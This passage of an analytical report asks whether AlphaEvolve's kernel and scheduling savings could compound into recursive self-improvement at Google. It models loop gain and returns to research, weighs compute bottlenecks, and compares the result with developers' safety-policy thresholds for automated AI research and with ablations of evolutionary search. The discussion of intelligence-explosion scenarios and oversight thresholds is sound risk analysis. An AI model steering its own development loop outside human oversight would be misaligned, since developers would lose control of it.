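Google could use a 1% saving to finish training sooner, but this would bring the next model forward by only a few days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomical, and 1% of nine months is less than three days. Google could also keep the run the same length and train the model slightly more, or use the saved time for other experiments.

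Some of the evidence that better models improve the search comes from an experiment on finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Google DeepMind ran the full system and a version with only a single small model three times each per problem, and the full system did better. But the gap between a small model and a mixture that includes a large one is far greater than 1% more training could produce. An effect that small would probably be indistinguishable from the random variation between searches.

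Training and testing the new model probably take up most of the months in each round, because connecting it to AlphaEvolve can be quick. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) dates the first Gemini 4 release to October 13, 2026. By October 26, a Gemini 4 model was the default in the Cloud version of AlphaEvolve.

### A one-time saving or a faster rate of improvement

Suppose training efficiency improves by 50% a year for other reasons. A one-time gain of 1% would put Google 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, in the first year and in the tenth. If the annual improvement instead rose from 50% to 51%, Google would be about 7% ahead after ten years, and its lead would keep growing.

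The tiling rule gives a one-time gain. It can help every later run that uses the kernel, but it doesn't save a further 1% each time. AlphaEvolve would raise the rate of improvement only if it kept finding new savings.

If each round of AlphaEvolve's savings cuts training time by 1% from the previous round's level, halving the original time takes 69 rounds, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. That would take more than 34 years at one round every six months, but about 16 months at one round a week.

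Savings could conceivably come every week, because one Gemini model can work on many components at once, before its successor is ready. But then one saving would not lead to the next, and the savings would stop when that model had found all it could.

### How large is 1%?

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about 2.3 days of growth. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which makes the saving equal to 2.6 to 2.0 days. Matching the fivefold trend through 1% savings alone would take about 160 of them a year.

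This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEvolve, since much of the growth comes from spending more money. A faster kernel, like a cheaper chip, allows more training on the same budget. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about nine days of progress, and matching the trend would take about 40 such savings a year.

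The effect on model quality is also small. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Even if more training compute explained that entire rise, 1% more compute would add less than 0.1 points.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, written L, is the part of the next round's improvement that this round's improvement causes, as a fraction of this round's. If a 1% saving causes a further saving of 0.3%, L is 0.3. The 0.3% saving then causes one of 0.09%, and so on. If L is below 1 and stays constant, a first gain g grows to

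g + gL + gL² + gL³ + … = g / (1 − L)

For a first saving of 1%, adding the percentages is slightly inexact, but the error is small.

| L | First round | Second round | Third round | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.11% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 1.43% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.81% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | No limit |

A loop gain of 0.1 or 0.3 adds little to the original saving. A loop gain of 0.9 eventually multiplies it by ten, but getting halfway to that total takes seven rounds, or three and a half years at six months a round.

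If L is 1, each saving causes another of the same size, and improvement continues at a steady pace without outside help. If L is above 1, each round's improvement is larger than the last. L could change between rounds, for example if the easiest savings run out first.

A steady series of savings does not prove that L is 1. If engineers gave AlphaEvolve a new kernel every six months and each search cut training time by 1%, the results would exactly match the last row of the table, even if no saving had helped to cause another. To measure L, Google would have to estimate what the later searches would have found without the earlier savings.

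A rough calculation is still possible for the direct route, in which Google spends the saved compute on training. Suppose a search with the current model would find a 1% saving, and a model trained with five times as much compute would find 2%. If savings rise smoothly with compute between those points, 1% more compute would raise the next saving from 1% to about 1.0043%. The first saving would therefore add only about 0.0043 percentage points to the next, which makes L about 0.004.

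Because the first saving lasts, it would also help later searches, but ten of them would together gain only about 0.04 percentage points. Changing the assumptions doesn't make this effect large. For L to reach 0.1, 1% more compute would have to raise the next saving from 1% to 1.1%. At that rate, five times as much compute would multiply the saving by about five million, which is impossible because no saving can exceed 100%.

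### When does a search pay for itself?

Searching also uses compute, so a saving frees compute for the next round only if it exceeds the cost of finding it. As an illustration, suppose a search tests 5,000 candidates at 100 compute-hours each, a cost that Google DeepMind considers feasible, and count a compute-hour as one hour on one accelerator:

- The search costs 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 chip-hours.
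- For a 1% saving to repay this, the training run must take at least 500,000 / 0.01 = 50 million chip-hours.
- That is about 21,000 chips running for 100 days.

The largest training runs are well above this size. On chips like the TPU v5e running at 40% of their peak speed, 50 million chip-hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 35 times as many, for xAI's language model Grok 4. With chips five times as fast, the Grok 4 run would still be about seven times the break-even size.

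The tiling search probably used much less compute, because timing a kernel does not take 100 hours. If each candidate needed six minutes on one chip, testing 5,000 of them would take 500 chip-hours. The faster kernel would save about that much in a 100-day training run on 21 chips.

These calculations leave out the language model's own computing, the engineers' time and any failed searches. If only one in ten of the compute-heavy searches succeeded, a training run would need about 208,000 chips for 100 days to break even. But one rule can serve several training runs and many smaller experiments, which spreads the computing used to find it across all of them.

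For a run on 100,000 chips lasting 100 days, a 1% saving is worth 2.4 million chip-hours, enough for nearly five of the expensive searches. But a company with a run that large could have done the searches without the saving, since all five would use only about 1% of the run's compute. The first saving would not have caused them, so even if each search found another 1%, that would not show that the loop has a gain well above 1. The supply of components with good evaluators, and of people to set up the searches, is more likely to limit how many searches Google runs.

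### Routes that could have a larger effect

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger system. Here the stronger system would be AlphaEvolve, which combines Gemini with thousands of tests and can find programs that Gemini alone would not write in one attempt. Google could train the next Gemini on the winning programs, and perhaps on the successive changes that led to them. Google DeepMind described this as a "natural next step" that would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too.

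This could have a larger effect than faster training because it directly improves the proposals that a search depends on. For example, a model that had learned from the 15 successive changes behind one of the matrix-multiplication programs might propose several such changes at once, so a later search could begin further ahead. If the previous round had saved 1% of training time, and the later search saved 1.3% instead of the 1% it would otherwise have saved, L would be 0.3.

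Whether distillation works this well depends on what the model learns. If it only memorizes a tiling rule for one kernel, it will do better on similar kernels and little else. If it learns which kinds of change tend to make programs faster, it could improve searches on many components. Google DeepMind mentions a related method, by Surina and colleagues, that keeps training the language model during the search, but says researchers need to investigate its benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale.

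AlphaEvolve can also work on the models more directly. In its report on AlphaEvolve's first year, Google DeepMind lists the building blocks of neural networks and the generation of synthetic training data among the system's uses. An improvement in either could make a model better at the same training cost, whereas a faster kernel only lowers the cost. The report gives no measured effect on Gemini for these uses.

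Saving engineers' time can also raise the rate of improvement. According to Google DeepMind, automating the kernel work lets engineers concentrate on "higher-level optimization problems". If a team spends 20% of its time tuning kernels and AlphaEvolve takes over all of that work, the time available for everything else rises from 80% to 100%, an increase of a quarter. The team keeps this extra time for as long as the automation works.

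The effect on the whole laboratory could be much smaller. If kernel engineers made up 2% of its technical staff, freeing a fifth of their time would free only 0.4% of the staff's total time. The freed time could have a larger effect than this, particularly if other researchers are waiting for a fast kernel before they can use a new chip. But engineers who have more ideas also need compute to test them, so extra time does not lead directly to faster progress.

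Google DeepMind also expects successful searches to persuade more people to prepare problems with reliable evaluators, leading to more discoveries. This could matter more than the compute any one search saves. How long this takes would depend partly on people, who have to notice the results, choose new problems and check that the evaluators measure the right thing.

### What Google has said about closing the loop

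Two of AlphaEvolve's developers, Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov, discussed this kind of self-improvement in an interview about the original system. According to the interview notes on VoiceRank, the feedback loop existed but operated over months. People still chose the problems, designed the evaluators, supplied the starting programs and interpreted the results. Novikov regarded this exchange between people and the system as the point of AlphaEvolve, because it improves the questions people ask as well as the answers they get.

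Google's statements in 2026 were more ambitious. In January, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the company was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Such a model might use the results of one search in the next without waiting months for a new training run. But Hassabis was describing research in progress, and the AlphaEvolve loop in the white paper works through successive versions of Gemini.

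In May, Google DeepMind predicted that the next breakthroughs would come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves". Its report contained no evidence that earlier savings had helped produce the new results.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. He made the comment in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29. Faisal explains that AI systems now help researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute for developing future Gemini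 models.

This covers much more than AlphaEvolve, and it makes the third link in the loop more plausible. If agents can choose and run experiments, Google can use saved compute without waiting for a researcher to be free. But Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu said people would keep overseeing the loop and did not claim that it runs by itself.

The interview also does not establish the loop gain. "A major factor" could describe AI tools that make every researcher faster, even if improvements from one generation of models contribute little to the next. The pace of releases is weak evidence too. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but these should not count as four rounds of the loop, because they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and may have shared much of their training.

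METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how much AI is speeding up model development at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This increase in the rate of improvement is far larger than a 1% saving in training could explain. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

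## Would repeated rounds speed up or run out?

When AI improves the software it runs on, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up later research. But each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more effort. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects, which they applied first to the productivity of whole economies and later to medicine, farming and computer hardware.

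### A model in which ideas get harder to find

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute required for a given result. Let E be research effort. The model is

growth rate of A = c × E^a × A^(−b)

where c is a constant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, attribute this law to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995.

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

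With a fixed team and b above zero, growth keeps slowing. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b). The ratio a/b, usually written r, is called the returns to research. Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

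In this table, a is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Doubling of A | r = 2 (b = 0.5) | r = 1 (b = 1) | r = 0.5 (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All four | 31 months | 4 years | 15 years |

In the r = 2 column, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real technology can do that, so the model must stop applying before then. Passing the threshold also doesn't have to bring sudden change. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is 1.2, and the tenth doubling still takes more than six months.

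The assumption that AI supplies all the effort matters as much as r. If a 1% rise in A raises research effort by k%, progress accelerates only if r × k exceeds 1. With r at 1.5, k would have to be above two thirds. This product plays much the same role as the loop gain in the previous section. For AlphaEvolve alone, k is probably very small, since people still choose the problems and build the evaluators.

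### Estimates of the returns to research

If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers have used this relationship, and more elaborate statistical versions of it, to estimate r from the history of software.

| Estimate | Field | r |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, a chess program | About 0.8 |
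| *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, citing the same work | Several kinds of software | About 1.25 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models | Central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Training of leading AI models | About 1 |

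Most of these numbers are above 1, but they are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill give ranges that extend both above and below 1, and consider their data on research effort very imperfect.

The main difficulty is deciding whose effort to count. Suppose a program's efficiency grows by 40% a year, the team that writes it grows by 60%, and the wider research field grows by 20%. Then r is about 0.7 if we count only the team and about 1.8 if we count the whole field. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort explained the data significantly better than assuming effort had no effect. Estimates that count only people will also make r too high if researchers ran far more experiments each year, because the progress came partly from the added computing power.

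Progress is also uneven. Stockfish improved through many small changes between 2013 and 2024, but its efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added neural networks. A forecast based on the small changes alone would have missed the jump, and one based on the jump would have overestimated progress in the years around it.

Cunningham and colleagues got their value of about 1 by assuming that efficiency triples each year and that research effort, measured by staff and chips, triples too. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and the last column below applies their method to each, with research effort still tripling each year.

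| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, the estimate they used | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, most recent estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Whether repeated rounds are predicted to speed up or run out depends on which published growth rate one uses, and we can't yet tell from the historical data which forecast is right.

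### Is AI research already past the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how much AI must help researchers for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency or training compute. If r is 1, the more capable model must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer to reach than the last.

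Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure was 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Over a similar period, the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI rose from roughly nothing to a factor of four, which works out to about 9% per point. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, it would be about 4% per point.

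The 15% threshold depends on r, however. With r at 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the 9% would already exceed it. The gain per point has probably been rising too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

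These figures cover all the work AI does in research, including writing code, running experiments and finding faults. AlphaEvolve's infrastructure savings are a small part of that, and they could run out even while AI research as a whole accelerates.

### Can more thinking replace chips?

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r is probably high enough for progress to accelerate once AI can do all the work of AI research. They think the first such systems might produce dramatically better successors within months, even without more chips. The most important objection is that AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think.

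To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now might have far more ideas than it could test.

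Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. This table shows research output as the amount of thinking grows and the number of chips stays fixed, starting from a point where both matter equally.

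| Amount of thinking | Output if the elasticity is 2 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking only doubles the output. However large r was, acceleration would then soon stop unless the supply of compute also grew.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys many more chips per researcher when researchers become expensive relative to chips, then researchers and chips are probably substitutes, but if it keeps the ratio about the same, they are probably complements.

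The two versions of the test gave opposite results. In the simpler version, which counts research compute directly, compute and researchers were substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the leading models, they were complements. The second version reflects the fact that experiments near the size of the leading models need more compute as those models grow. A company with ten times as many chips can run no more experiments than before if each experiment also needs ten times the compute. Data on four companies cannot show which version is right.

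Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute for a training run, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Eth and Davidson also argue that more efficient training can shorten training runs, which take months, and note that past algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

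This reply is strongest for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat past progress just by having more ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

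capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling A again changes nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

Epoch AI also suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, might account for most software progress. AI systems can help select and produce data, so this progress could also speed up, but it has little to do with faster kernels.

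Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could test the bottleneck directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers might guess wrong, but they have seen which projects were delayed by a shortage of chips.

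### What a compute bottleneck would mean for AlphaEvolve

A shortage of chips would make AlphaEvolve's savings more valuable, because they add to the scarce input. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more compute raises research output by 0.5% at the start, when thinking and chips matter equally, and by 0.99% once there is 100 times as much thinking. But the shortage doesn't make the savings themselves any larger, and 1% more compute can't raise output by more than 1%.

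The total saving also depends on how much of a laboratory's work uses the improved kernel. If a laboratory divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with about a tenth going to final training runs, a kernel that saves 1% on those runs alone frees only 0.1% of the total. If experiments use the kernel just as much, it frees about 1%. Google has not published how much of Gemini's experimental work uses the improved kernel.

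*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also distinguishes between two kinds of AI progress. In its model, greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one kind cannot fully make up for too little of another. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks and concerns only whether AI can replace human thinking.

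A better tiling rule only improves efficiency. It reduces the computing time existing AI work needs, but it doesn't shorten the delay when a search can't proceed until a person designs a reliable evaluator. A model that can design and check the evaluator itself would shorten that delay.

### How soon do infrastructure gains run out?

Efficiency in a data center has physical limits. A fleet cannot use more than 100% of its processors, and a kernel cannot do arithmetic faster than its chip. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. By contrast, they report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

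Suppose that 5% of Google's fleet was stranded before AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was introduced. Seven gains of 0.7% of the fleet would recover 4.9%, so even a perfect scheduler could not achieve an eighth gain of that size.

Training has more room for improvement, but still not much. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed during training, which is plausible, perfect software would make training 2.5 times as fast. Getting there would take 92 rounds that each cut training time by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, other research provides the same gain in ten months.

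By Amdahl's law, gains also shrink before a component reaches its limit. Suppose a training run has two parts that take 50 days each, and in each round AI can halve the time of the first part but can't speed up the second. The first round saves 25 days, and the second saves 12.5.

| Round | Improved part | Other part | Total | Saving in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 days | 50 days | 100 days | None |
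| 1 | 25 days | 50 days | 75 days | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5 days | 50 days | 62.5 days | 17% |
| 3 | 6.25 days | 50 days | 56.25 days | 10% |
| 4 | 3.1 days | 50 days | 53.1 days | 6% |

Each round improves the first part just as much, but the effect on the total shrinks quickly. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Progress continues at the same pace only if AI also starts improving the other part.

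### Could new targets keep the savings coming?

Stronger models can find gains where weaker ones got stuck, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the compiler experiments with the help of the older model's best rule. They can also work on more components. But each component has a limit, and engineers usually begin with the ones that use the most compute. If AlphaEvolve made every operation in a training run 23% faster, instead of just one kernel, the whole run would take about 19% less time. That is far more than the 1% saving, but it would still be a one-time gain.

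Each new chip gives AlphaEvolve more code to optimize, since code that suits one chip may be slow on the next. But the gains from successive chips would not multiply. Suppose kernels start at 50% of each new chip's peak speed and a search raises that to 80%, making them 1.6 times as fast. After three generations of chips, the kernels run at 80% of peak, which is still 1.6 times as fast as they would be without any search, not 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 times. Google would still benefit from reaching 80% sooner on each chip.

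The limits can move if a program does less arithmetic. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices saves only 2% of the multiplications. New network architectures and training methods can save much more, because they change how much calculation a model requires. If AI could improve these as reliably as it improves tilings, gains might continue for many more rounds.

Testing new architectures takes far more compute, though. By the previous section's estimate, a search of 5,000 tilings could take as little as 500 chip-hours. If testing each architecture meant training a small model for 1,000 chip-hours, 5,000 candidates would take five million chip-hours, or 10,000 times as much. The best candidate might then lose its advantage in a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little compute, as in making inference faster, and less where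 it takes a lot, as in designing architectures. AlphaEvolve can therefore find gains most easily in infrastructure, but those gains should also be among the first to run out.

The stock of chips can grow if better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, which then helps train better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model, although they expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. Data-center savings can help by cutting costs, but Google would still have to build the new capacity and find power for it.

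### How AI developers define a dramatic speedup

AI developers' safety policies set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because other dangerous abilities could then appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was current in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was current in July 2026. The OpenAI row describes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

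| Developer | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic | The rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
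| OpenAI | "High": AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | "Critical": AI outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic's example is the easiest to compare with AlphaEvolve's savings because it includes numbers. In it, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times.

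A 1% saving in training raises the normal year's gain from 9 times to about 9.09 times. Reaching 81 times would take 219 savings of that size within the year, or one every 40 hours. Even raising chips from 40% of their peak speed to 100% would multiply the gain by only 2.5, and reaching 81 times requires multiplying it by 9. That improvement could also happen only once, while the threshold concerns a trend that seems likely to continue. Infrastructure savings alone therefore can't take a company across this threshold and keep it there.

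According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the company clarified in April 2026 that the doubling refers to progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. An engineer who writes code four times as fast does not make models improve four times as fast, because experiments, training and decisions also take time. The company also compares the new rate of progress with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This prevents a single unusually good model from counting as an acceleration.

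Google gives no number for "substantially", so its first threshold is harder to apply. The company expects any acceleration to come from models built into larger systems and workflows rather than from a model alone. AlphaEvolve is one such system. Google also says it may use evidence of its own research speed in its assessments. The published savings show that AI has reduced the resources needed for some of Google's development work, but not that AI progress at Google is substantially faster than before. Kavukcuoglu's remark about recursive self-improvement, if taken literally, suggests that other uses of AI might have had such an effect.

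### Developers' findings in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. METR's central estimate in October matches the doubling described in the current policy, but its range is too wide to establish whether progress had doubled. METR's comparison period also differs from Anthropic's baseline, because AI was already contributing to research by the end of METR's period.

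OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. It rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may release a "High" model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and a "Critical" model requires safeguards even during development.

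The wording behind these ratings may have changed, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. A "High" rating also describes what a model can do rather than how much faster research has become. The kernel-writing tests in several developers' reports on new models have the same limitation, because they measure a useful skill under test conditions.

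Independent checks would make the ratings more informative. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It also criticizes the "Critical" threshold for not explaining what counts as a superhuman research scientist, given that AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks.

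### Observations that would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be the savings that several generations of models found on the same component. Google would need to keep the chip and the search budget the same, let each new Gemini model continue from the previous best program, and publish every result, including failures. Successive savings of 1%, 0.4% and 0.1% would suggest that little was left to improve. Savings of 1%, 1.2% and 1.5% would suggest that models were getting better faster than improvements were getting harder to find, at least for a while.

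The chip and the search budget have to stay the same, because a new chip creates easy savings again and a longer search could hide that improvements were getting harder to find.

Google could also test how much the better model contributed by giving an old model and a new one the same starting program and the same budget, and repeating each search several times to average out luck. If both models found similar savings, the model's progress would not explain the gain. If only the new one succeeded, that would be evidence that better models lead to better searches. So far, the evidence for this comes mostly from comparisons between very different models.

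Other observations would help to distinguish the views:

| Observation | If gains are running out | If gains are compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly savings from all components together, on the same chips | They fall once the largest components have had their turn | They stay level or grow as models take on harder components |
| Distance from the physical limit | Most important kernels are already close to it | Gains come increasingly from using less arithmetic |
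| Search effort behind each 1% saving | It rises with every generation | It stays level or falls |
| Progress when a team gets more AI labor but no more chips | It soon levels off | It keeps rising |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, with people and chips held constant | It slows down | It speeds up |

The last row is the most direct test of the growth model, but no leading laboratory holds its staff and chips constant, so researchers have to estimate how much of any speedup comes from growth in each. To make this possible, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Figures for training compute since 2024 would also help, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether a model is more efficient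 or just had more training.

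## Which matters most: the language model, the search or the evaluator?

To repeat AlphaEvolve's results, a company would need a language model to propose changes, a search program to manage them and an evaluator to score them. Anyone can rent a strong model, and several search programs are free. An evaluator for a data center is harder to get, because it requires a simulator, records of past jobs and engineers who know what can go wrong. If the evaluator matters most, a rival could rent Google's models and still be unable to find a scheduling rule like the one in Borg.

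Studies from 2026 suggest that the elaborate parts of the search matter least. The model has to be good enough to propose useful changes, and after that the results depend heavily on how people state the problem and test the answers. The evidence comes from mathematics, programming contests, GPU kernels and small systems problems. Google has not published a comparison of these components for its scheduling or tiling work.

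### The 2025 experiments

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system gets. Google DeepMind ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Tasks |
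|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Evolved prompts | Stopped evolving the instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the loss function, the formula that the program tries to minimize | Matrix multiplication |
| Larger model | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

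Removing any of these parts lowered the results. But neither task involved infrastructure, where some of the parts probably mattered less. Whole-file editing, for example, can't have been essential for a seven-line scheduling rule.

The test without evolution also removed two things at once: AlphaEvolve's ability to build on its earlier improvements and the database that maintains a varied set of programs. The result shows that the two together helped, but not whether the database contributed. Later studies tested them separately.

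### Is evolution better than asking again?

The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best one. Developers often don't compare evolution with this alternative. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that optimize recommendation and ranking software, which found that none of their developers had run a random search with the same budget.

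In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared simple methods with an evolutionary system on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. AlphaEvolve's code is private, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Another simple method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

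Gideoni did part of this work as an intern at Sakana, and Risi works there, so they had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. But they ran it only once per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. AlphaEvolve's published results still beat the better simple method on five problems. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres, and none of the $20 searches placed more than 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more guidance from experts.

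Comparisons between evolutionary search and independent sampling depend heavily on how the budget is measured. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so it costs more than a fresh request. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the pieces of text by which providers bill their models. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, one evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as one independent program. Comparing 1,000 candidates from each method therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

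Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, making 15 comparisons. At equal token cost, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of them and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23–28%. That problem asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Small edits to a good arrangement kept improving it, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was nearly as good.

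Three of the five tasks resemble AlphaEvolve's work for Google: scheduling requests to a language model, planning cheap data transfers and ordering database transactions. Evolution gained little on any of them with GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by 53–59% on data transfers and by 6–25% on the other two. How much evolution helps therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Evolution was still improving when the main comparison stopped, so a longer search might favor it.

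### Refining one program at a time

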